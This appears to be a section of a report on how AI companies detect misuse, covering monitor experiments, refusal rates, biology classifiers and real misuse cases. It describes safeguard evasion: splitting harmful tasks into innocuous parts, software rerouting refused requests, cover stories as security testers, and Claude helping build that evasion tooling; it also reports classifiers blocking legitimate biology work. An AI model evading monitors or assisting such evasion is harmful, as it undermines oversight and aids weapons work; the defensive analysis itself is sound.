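Attackers can also learn from which requests get through. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who used a standard learning algorithm and saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who didn't adapt. The defender learns nothing comparable, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

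The researchers also tested practical defences, including versions of the clustering monitor and the sequential monitor. On the main test, the sequential monitor was the best defence that stayed within the limits on false blocks, but it stopped only 2.4% of attacks in a single attempt. The same design had about 95% recall in the Pramod benchmark, where it could read the whole conversation and flag up to 10% of benign cases, whereas here it could block only 1% of requests for the same parts.

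The main difficulty was telling an attacker's request for a part from an honest one. Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the relevant parts from ordinary traffic with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they were about as likely to block an honest request for a part as an attacker's. In the odds formula from the discussion of base rates, r/f was close to 1 among these requests, so a flag provided almost no evidence of an attack. A defence with perfect knowledge of what each request was for stopped every attack when it kept one record for the whole service, but it also blocked 22% of the matching benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it stopped no attacks.

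These results depend on how the researchers built the test. They assigned the attacker's role at random among requests for the same part, so no monitor could do better by reading the text more carefully. They also kept only the 91 of 262 tasks for which every part had at least ten benign versions. A harmful project would be easier to stop if it needed a part that honest people rarely request. On a separate set of tasks, with only one benign request for each of the attacker's, the attacker's success rate against the sequential monitor was 40% with one attempt and 84% with five.

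In the simulations, an attacker whose request is blocked can also open another account for free. If each block led to a ban and a new account took a week to obtain, making sixteen attempts at every part would take far longer. Sun and colleagues accept that their result would not apply to systems with costly accounts, verified identities or limits on repeated attempts. Each of these measures would make access harder for some honest users.

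### How test design affects the results

The experiments gave the defender very different information.

| Study | Harmful test material | What connected the parts | How the defender prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | 50 biology questions | A shared account | Trained on a fifth of the attack's prompts |
| Pramod and colleagues | 582 agent conversations | A shared conversation | Mostly written instructions |
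| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | 50 hacking attacks | Similar content | Set thresholds on separate data |
| Liao and colleagues | Parts of held-out tasks | Similar content | Trained on other split tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | 91 programming tasks | No reliable link | Trained on tasks built in the same way |

The small question sets limit how far the uplift figures generalise. With 50 questions, an attack that succeeds on half of them could have a true success rate of about 36% to 64%. Repeating the same questions averages out randomness in a model's answers but doesn't show how the attack would do on other questions.

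The simulated users also differ from real ones. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, each user's history was a random sample of requests. A real virologist's questions follow from one another, which could help a monitor recognise an honest project or could make the project look like a harmful plan. In the 2026 studies, language models wrote many of the benign requests and replies. Sun and colleagues found that all their benign versions shared an opening that the attacker's requests lacked. One simple classifier used this opening to separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999, but its AUC fell to 0.49, about chance, once they removed the opening.

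All the studies used attack rates far higher than those of catastrophic misuse. About half the conversations in the main test by Pramod and colleagues were harmful, and at least 1% were harmful in the distributed attack study. Precision would be far lower on live traffic, where such attacks are much rarer.

A defender's familiarity with the attack can matter more than the choice of monitor. Sun and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and then tested it on 11 new families of tasks. On the familiar kind of task, the sequential monitor blocked 0.6% of matching benign requests. On the new families, it stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked 65% of matching benign requests, which would make the service unusable for people with legitimate reasons to make them. The researchers then used the new tasks to choose the best monitor and threshold. Attackers still succeeded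 in a single attempt 96% of the time when 1% of benign requests were blocked, and 60% of the time when 10% were blocked.

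## What deployed systems reveal about false alarms and coverage

Researchers who simulate honest users have to guess what real users ask about and how they phrase it. A company that runs a detector on live traffic can measure how often the detector flags an exchange and how much of the traffic it covers. The company can't count the misuse that the detector misses, because a missed attack looks like any other exchange in the records.

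### What a company can count

Classifiers on a live service leave a record of flags. The company also knows how many flagged requests it refused or rerouted, how many users complained or appealed, and what share of traffic passed through a classifier in the first place (the coverage). None of these is recall. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, as before,

share of traffic flagged = br + (1 − b)f

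A company that deploys a detector directly observes only the share of traffic it flags. If one exchange in ten million is catastrophic misuse, then of two detectors with the same false alarms, one that catches every attack flags only 0.00001% more of the traffic than one that misses them all. Reviewers can read the flagged cases and work out how often the detector finds real misuse, but not what share of all misuse it finds. If they confirm one case a month, the detector may have caught the only attacker that month or one of fifty.

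Comparing two detectors that work differently can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If a live classifier finds 40 real cases, a slower offline monitor finds 30, and 20 cases are on both lists, then the classifier found 20 of the monitor's 30. That puts its recall at about two thirds, which implies 60 cases in all. This works only if the detectors miss cases independently. If a disguise hides another 100 cases from both detectors, the classifier's real recall is 25%, but the estimate is still two thirds.

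Good news from live systems is ambiguous for the same reason. All the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than the company's Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards could explain the lack of cases involving the more capable models. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, and attackers who used it may also have been better at avoiding detection.

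### Refusals on Anthropic's live traffic

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They measured this on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system that followed in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic but don't act on the scores. The test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would mean about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

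In a shadow deployment, users' reactions don't affect how many requests are flagged. On a live system, some people reword a blocked request and send it again, which adds flags, while others stop asking, which reduces them. Because a shadow deployment refuses no one, however, it can't show how honest users or attackers would respond to a refusal.

It's unclear how much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is a real improvement, because the 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If conversations averaged five queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.25% of conversations would include a refusal, which is within the uncertainty of the 2025 figure.

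The new architecture doesn't explain most of the drop either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of input and output classifiers for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%. The final system refused 0.05%, nearly 40% more than the cascade, perhaps partly because its probe flags more benign scientific requests. Its clearest advantage over the cascade is that it needs about an eighth of the computing.

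These rates also depend on the traffic. The researchers had set the thresholds of the rebuilt pair and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. With the same thresholds on Anthropic's own traffic, the pair refused at about three quarters of that rate and the exchange classifier at well under half of it.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't quite a false positive rate. The difference depends on which refusals count as correct. Suppose that 0.03% of exchanges contain material the classifier is supposed to stop, most of it from students, curious people and testers, and that the classifier stops 90% of it. Correct refusals then make up 0.027% of traffic, and subtracting them from the 0.05% refusal rate leaves 0.023% as false positives. If the company instead counts a refusal as correct only when the user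 is a would-be attacker, nearly all of the 0.05% are false positives.

An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a total block on one profession. If virology makes up one exchange in 10,000, refusing all of it adds only 0.01 percentage points to that average, so a company could report a rate of 0.05% while virologists found the product useless.

Some interruptions don't appear as refusals. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a technical report on the model's testing, reports that the model very rarely refused benign prompts in tests related to the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Those tests measured the model's own willingness to answer. A separate classifier was sending almost every biology question to another model, so a biologist would have received an answer each time, but not from the model they had chosen.

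### Fable 5 and the biology block

When Fable 5 went on general release, its classifier blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, an event Anthropic calls a fallback. The company did this deliberately, arguing that one missed catastrophe could do more harm than a great many false alarms. Anthropic says it knew the block would frustrate legitimate biology users. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company worked on a more precise classifier.

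Staff then rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules, generated new training data from the revised version and retrained the classifier. They checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. People who ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks.

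The 85% drop in fallbacks shows how imprecise the first classifier was. Of every 100 fallbacks at launch, about 15 remain. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one correctly caught, at most about 15 of the original 100 concerned harmful or dual-use material. The true number is probably lower, because the new classifier still has a safety margin.

The 85% reduction in flags is much weaker evidence about the new classifier's recall, because dropping 85% of the old flags at random would produce the same reduction. Anthropic says it verified that harmful and dual-use requests still generally trigger the classifier, but it gives no detection rate from before or after the change. The reduction on live traffic may also differ from the one in testing, since people who had given up asking Fable 5 about biology may start again.

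Professional biologists gained little from the update, because Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The update may remove nearly every interruption for a nurse but very few for a virologist, so the 85% average is another figure that depends on whose questions the company counts.

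Complaints from scientists can reveal this kind of unevenness, and Anthropic asks users for feedback on the safeguards. A specialist can identify which harmless question the classifier stopped and explain why it was harmless, which an overall rate can't show. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of false alarms, because some researchers will switch to another company's model without telling anyone, and others won't notice that a weaker model answered. An attacker can also pose as a frustrated scientist and ask for looser rules, so a company has reason to check who is complaining before it acts.

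### Checking who is asking

Anthropic is now trying to gather information from outside the conversation that the text of a dual-use request can't provide. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company takes a similar approach with its September 2026 model. According to Anthropic, safeguards on the general version, Fable 5.1, block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's trusted-access schemes follow the same principle.

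Verification changes the odds of misuse before any classifier runs. If 90% of honest virologists pass the check and only 1% of attackers do, the odds that someone who passes is an attacker are a ninetieth of what they were before the check. A threshold that blocks the whole subject for the general public may then let verified virologists through.

But the check also makes anyone left outside the scheme more likely to be an attacker. The unverified group keeps 10% of the honest virologists and 99% of the attackers, so the odds that one of its members is an attacker rise about tenfold. A company that minimises expected loss should therefore treat unverified users more strictly than before, and more strictly still as the scheme gets better at separating honest users from attackers. Those refused may include honest students, independent researchers and small laboratories that can't produce the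 right documents.

The ninetyfold gain also depends on attackers failing the check. A dishonest employee of a real laboratory passes as easily as any colleague, and someone with a stolen password can skip the check. If half of all attackers can use one of these routes, and they get in as often as honest virologists do, verification only halves the odds that a user who gets in is an attacker.

Both routes have been used, though not for biological attacks as far as anyone knows. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with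 no biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

Attackers have also used stolen accounts and keys against the customers who own them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic caught several such attacks only by examining many requests over time. Verified accounts need this kind of monitoring at least as much as ordinary ones, because a thief who steals one also gets its looser safeguards.

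An attacker might also use a trusted customer's access by planting instructions where that customer's AI agent will read them. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that people who want free use of its models already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents on a large scale, and that no significant operation of this kind seems to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against large, lasting hijacks, but weaker evidence against hijacks by someone who needs only a few good answers and doesn't care what they cost.

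### Eleven months without biology classifiers

An exemption can also remove safeguards for people nobody meant to trust. In its Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that no blocking biology classifier ran from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

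Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors couldn't have kept out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it plans for, and that before April 2026 somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red teamer.

The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. This traffic would have looked harmless in the company's statistics.

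Comparing expected with actual flags might have exposed the gap within a day. The contractors generated an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day on these platforms. At the shadow deployment's rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would have flagged about 200 of them daily. Zero flags from a group that included professional red teamers could hardly have been chance. A count for the whole service would have hidden this, so a company needs to make the comparison separately for each route into its models. It can also send harmless test messages that should trigger a flag and check whether they do.

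After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The search rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

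This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly sought a weapon, but weaker evidence that nobody sought one by carefully imitating benign requests. Sonnet 5's recall on disguised requests is as uncertain as any other classifier's. Misuse would also have been hardest to spot among the red-teaming transcripts, since red teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. If one of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had an 8% chance of including it. If ten had been, the sample would still have had a more than 40% chance of missing them all.

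Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it believes serious help with a biological weapon takes sustained use over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each, so many contractors used the models heavily over time. Someone could have split a project across many short conversations. Reviewing each person's whole history would address this possibility better than searching for harmful content transcript by transcript.

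The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety assessment. Its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) appeared while the classifiers were still off and didn't consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk its models posed in February was low, rather than "very low" as it originally wrote. It adds that the gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

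The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if somebody claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had found a way around them without needing a jailbreak. Classifiers that cover 99% of traffic and catch 90% of the attacks in it would catch about 89% of attackers spread at random across all traffic, but none who know where the uncovered 1% is.

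### Searching for misuse that no classifier describes

Classifiers find only the kinds of misuse they are trained or instructed to find. To discover other kinds, a company has to search its traffic without knowing exactly what it is looking for, and there is far too much traffic for people to read. Companies therefore use language models to sample conversations, summarise them and flag any that seem to need closer review.

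Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. The monitoring is mainly meant to catch AI agents that misbehave rather than people who misuse them, but the sampling problems are the same. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, 0.2% of most other traffic in which the model uses tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. At 25%, a monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten suspicious exchanges. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for ten exchanges, 18% for a hundred and 86% for a thousand. A low sampling rate can therefore reveal a long campaign but will almost certainly miss a short one.

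An exchange that the system reads may not be reported to a person. A second stage removes common false alarms, and a hierarchical summary, which summarises summaries of many records, lists the most worrying actions first. Researchers read about 50 cases a week. thezvi notes that the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases also lost most of the true positives.

That trade can still be worth making when reviewers have little time. Suppose one first-stage flag in 1,000 is genuine, and the second stage keeps 40% of the genuine ones while raising precision from 0.1% to about 7%. Reviewers who read 50 cases a week would then find three or four genuine ones, compared with one every 20 weeks if they picked from the first-stage flags at random. But the company loses 60% of the real cases that the first stage caught. As thezvi points out, this matters less if the losses are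 random than if they follow a pattern that somebody could learn and exploit.

Monitoring customers' conversations raises a privacy problem that internal monitoring doesn't. Anthropic addresses this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which it first described in 2024 under the name Clio. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. The system groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each cluster. The system then drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or accounts. People who use the results see only the descriptions and counts.

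In a 2026 trial, Anthropic ran the tool for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules, although nobody had specified which violations to look for. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers and withheld only details of how users had got around its safeguards.

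Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose wording remained in the description. Anthropic then planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

This makes the tool safer for users but less able to find rare misuse. If one conversation in ten million is catastrophic, a sample of 250,000 has about a 2.5% chance of containing even one. If it did, the minimum cluster size would remove that conversation or merge it into a larger group. For example, a conversation in which an attacker posed as a vaccine researcher would end up in a cluster about vaccine research. A fraud network responsible for one conversation in a thousand would be far easier to detect because the sample would contain about 250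 of its conversations. The trial also left out business and API customers, so it could not have revealed misuse through their accounts.

The descriptions can also make ordinary traffic look dangerous. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The instructions for describing clusters slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, which can lead Claude to assume the worst. That bias is tolerable when staff use the clusters as leads to investigate, but it would inflate estimates of how common misuse is.

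Anthropic recommends that researchers let Claude answer that nothing is notable, or search only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. The second remedy reduces false alarms but defeats the purpose of a search for unknown misuse, because it leaves out every conversation the classifier missed.

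## How real misuse was disguised and found

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of misuse they have found in their own traffic. These accounts describe real people pursuing their own goals, which experiments and bounty contests can only imitate. The most detailed is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which includes five cases in biology. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of its products' possible misuse for biological weapons.

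### Five biology cases

The users in all five biology cases were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. All of them got around controls that exclude people in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military institute.

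Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. The platform sent its traffic through US servers to hide its location and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers also bought access from unofficial resellers and built software that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of that software, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

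Anthropic banned the accounts that month, but the operator was back within days. Before releasing a new version, the developers now tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. This hides the research from the classifier that first found it, so Anthropic would receive fewer flags from this operator even if the scientists began asking more dangerous questions. Claude still helped edit documents from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic was still banning connected accounts when it published the report.

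Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher asked for ordinary scientific help, such as planning studies, analysing data and editing text, and appeared to work at a credible institution. The account used rented US servers and an email address with an automatically generated name. Anthropic doesn't say how it found the account.

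The researcher did all this work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic credits the classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the researcher on the weaker ones, and judges that Claude's help was mainly clerical. If so, the classifiers greatly reduced the uplift. But Anthropic mentions no blocked attempts on a stronger model in this case, and the researcher may have chosen weak models for another reason, such as price.

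A customer of an unofficial reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account was more suspicious than the request. The reseller had created it from a random email address shortly before use, and its operators logged in through the same intermediary servers as a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. More than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days. A monitor that assessed the account's whole history would therefore have been assessing mostly other people's work, with the grant application only a tiny part of it.

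The last two cases concern toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new molecules.

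The researcher on the national programme also used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague. The instruction suggests concealment, but a scientist might also give it to protect unpublished results. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional limits. Anthropic doesn't say how long either researcher had been using Claude.

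### Harmful projects in ordinary-looking parts

The same report describes six cases of work on conventional weapons. In the four that involved designing weapons or writing software for them, people split the work across many Claude sessions to hide its full purpose.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude as a team of software engineers, assigning separate copies to write code, do research and review results. The code was guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group hid its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests and missed others. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

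Anthropic found the Yemeni group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work, but doesn't say how long the group had been active. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a usable weapon. Banning the group had a limited effect because it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

Freelancers in Russia who were building a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. They had opened the accounts by early 2026 and began the weapons project in mid-May, so they had months to build up the kind of familiar accounts that defenders trusted in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. Anthropic couldn't verify the freelancers' claims of funding from Russian state bodies.

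A Russian user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. The emails to suppliers hid the final recipient of the goods, and for one order the user claimed a civilian biomedical purpose. Anthropic says that such requests "seem individually mundane". But the user also asked for briefings to a director, which openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A detector could have recognised the scheme from a single briefing, but would have found little evidence of it in the price enquiries alone. Anthropic doesn't say how long the procurement lasted, and for some orders it couldn't confirm whether the final customer was part of Russia's government or defence industry.

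OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who took a similar approach when using several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. ChatGPT refused their direct requests, so they asked for pieces of code that also had legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. They returned to the same code across several conversations, which suggested continuing development rather than casual testing. They also posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. OpenAI doesn't say which clue came first or how long the work lasted. It couldn't check what the criminals did outside ChatGPT, and it found no evidence that ChatGPT gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

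Anthropic reports that, in a similar case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user building spying software. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the case can't be compared numerically with the experiments on decomposition.

Sometimes the evidence of harm is outside the conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the studio advertised the characters as human and charged people to talk to them. Reading all the exchanges together might have revealed the scale of the operation, but the evidence of deception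 was in the advertising.

### Spies who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an attack on about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

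The cover story worked until mid-September 2025, when the operation's sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, far more than people could type. Speed alone doesn't prove an attack, since real security testers also automate their work, but it gives investigators a reason to look. After the detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before detection or which monitor raised the alarm.

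This campaign was visible largely because of its size. The spies had Claude do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which took a great many requests. The scientist who wanted a grant application needed only about an hour, so there would have been very little activity for the same kind of monitor to detect.

### Questions before the Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, US soldier Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people. Police then reviewed what he had typed into ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

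The man who rented the Cybertruck that later exploded asked an AI about fireworks, as anyone planning a party might. But the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) also describes a series of questions about how to get and use explosive materials, which he asked the day before he rented the truck. TechSpot reports that he asked his questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion.

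That was too little time to build up much of a history, but a reviewer could still have had days to act on a flag. The Associated Press mentions no warning from OpenAI before the explosion. Police also had an advantage over any detector because they already knew what Livelsberger had done when they read his questions. Knowing about the explosion makes a question about fireworks look sinister, though such questions are usually harmless.

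How much ChatGPT contributed is also uncertain. The News International quoted Sheriff Kevin McMahill as saying there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used it to help plan the attack. But he might have found the same facts with a search engine, so this doesn't establish that ChatGPT made him more capable of carrying out the attack. The experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

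### What exposed the users

The table sets out what first brought each of the main cases to light, as far as the companies or police have disclosed it.

| Case | First lead | What the model or its classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant | Biology classifier | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu research | Undisclosed | Let the work through on weak models |
| Orthopoxvirus grant | Undisclosed | Let the work through |
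| Two toxin projects | Undisclosed | Let most of the work through |
| Rockets in Yemen | Internal investigation | Blocked many requests but missed others |
| Russian procurement | Undisclosed | Drafted emails and briefings |
| Malware in parts | Undisclosed | Refused direct requests but supplied parts |
| Espionage campaign | Sustained activity | Accepted the cover story |
| Las Vegas explosion | Police search afterwards | Answered at least some questions |

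A content classifier clearly provided the first lead in only one of these ten cases. The true number may be higher, because an "internal investigation" can start with a classifier's flag. For example, one Chinese researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic linked the researcher to military research institutions using both account data and content that its safeguards had flagged.

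Even in the chikungunya case, the classifier found only a suspicious grant application. Investigators had to examine accounts and network traffic to find the platform and its dozens of users. They also learned how the same people were reaching Claude by other routes, which blocking that one request did not stop.

Conversations also gave investigators clues about users' aims and affiliations that a classifier could miss if it checks only for dangerous instructions. Users often tell an AI model about their work because it then gives better answers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who ran fake social media accounts and uploaded a report on their own aims and methods to ChatGPT. In another operation, the vocabulary of the prompts suggested links to China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't establish exactly whom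 the users worked for.

Other leads came from outside the AI service. OpenAI's phishing case study, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's investigation in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute. Someone preparing a biological attack in private may leave no such evidence until it is too late to stop the attack.

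Account data has a similar weakness as evidence of misuse. In all five biology cases, people were hiding their location, which gave Anthropic a reason to ban them whatever they were working on. A scientist with a genuine account in a country Anthropic serves could send the same requests without giving Anthropic that reason.

### When nobody knows the intent

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and chose caution because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told him that Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon, but that gain-of-function research at a military institution was "concerning".

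As with refusals, the precision of these bans depends on what counts as a correct ban. If evading regional limits is enough, all five biology bans were correct and precision was 100%. If the work must fall within the subjects the classifier was built to restrict, Anthropic's account supports two of the five, or 40%. If the user must have meant harm, precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The same uncertainty affects any attempt to learn from the cases. If Anthropic trained a classifier on all five, it might learn to flag ordinary virologists who use intermediary servers if the cases were labelled malicious, or to miss a real weapons programme that uses a cover story if they were labelled benign.

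Military affiliation may be only weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose that one in 1,000 projects of this kind supports a weapons programme, and that such projects are 20 times as likely as others to take place at a military institute. A project at a military institute would then have about a 2% chance of supporting a weapons programme. A company could still reasonably ban everyone in that group, since a missed weapons programme might do far more harm than 49 unjustified bans. But the public could learn almost nothing from the bans about how many weapons programmes had used the model.

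Even a full account of the user's intentions might not reveal misuse. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could truthfully describe a harmless purpose. To catch this kind of misuse, an AI company has to find out what the scientist's institution will do with the results, which even the institution's own staff may not know.

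Anthropic concludes that content classifiers alone can't separate benefit from harm in this kind of biology and that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced capabilities. The toxin cases support the first claim well, since the classifier worked as intended and still couldn't determine the research's purpose. They support the second less directly, because verified access would stop the scientists who had to hide their locations but not a Biopreparat researcher whose employer appeared respectable to the public.

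### How far outsiders can trust the reports

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". It chose them from the misuse it had detected, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all misuse it detects.

The way a company searches for misuse can also create patterns in the cases it finds. Suppose that half of all biologists who misuse a model hide their location, and that the company catches 80% of them but only 5% of those who don't. Location-hiding would then appear in 94% of the cases it finds, though only 50% of the misusers do it. All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved evasion of regional limits, but this may reflect how Anthropic searches.

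Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. This suggests that many scientists hide their location only to get access. The number can't be used as a base rate for biological misuse, because Anthropic searched only activity it had already linked to these institutions and doesn't say how many of the 35 it found concerning.

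News coverage made the safeguards look more effective than the details suggest. WPLG ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), and Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked "five concerning chats". But in four of the biology cases, Claude had helped with most of the work before Anthropic banned the accounts.

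Critics have questioned whether the biology cases were dangerous. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news report, cites the virologist Kristian Andersen, who told *Science* that many or all of the experiments were basic research. He said scientists often study mutations already found in nature by adding them to a suitable virus or a harmless stand-in. Wain-Hobson writes in *Anthropic Park 2* that Andersen also worries that AI companies can decide for themselves which research is dangerous and shut it down. Another virologist, Marc Eloit, saw nothing in the cases that scientists couldn't have done without AI, but thought AI put such work within reach of more people.

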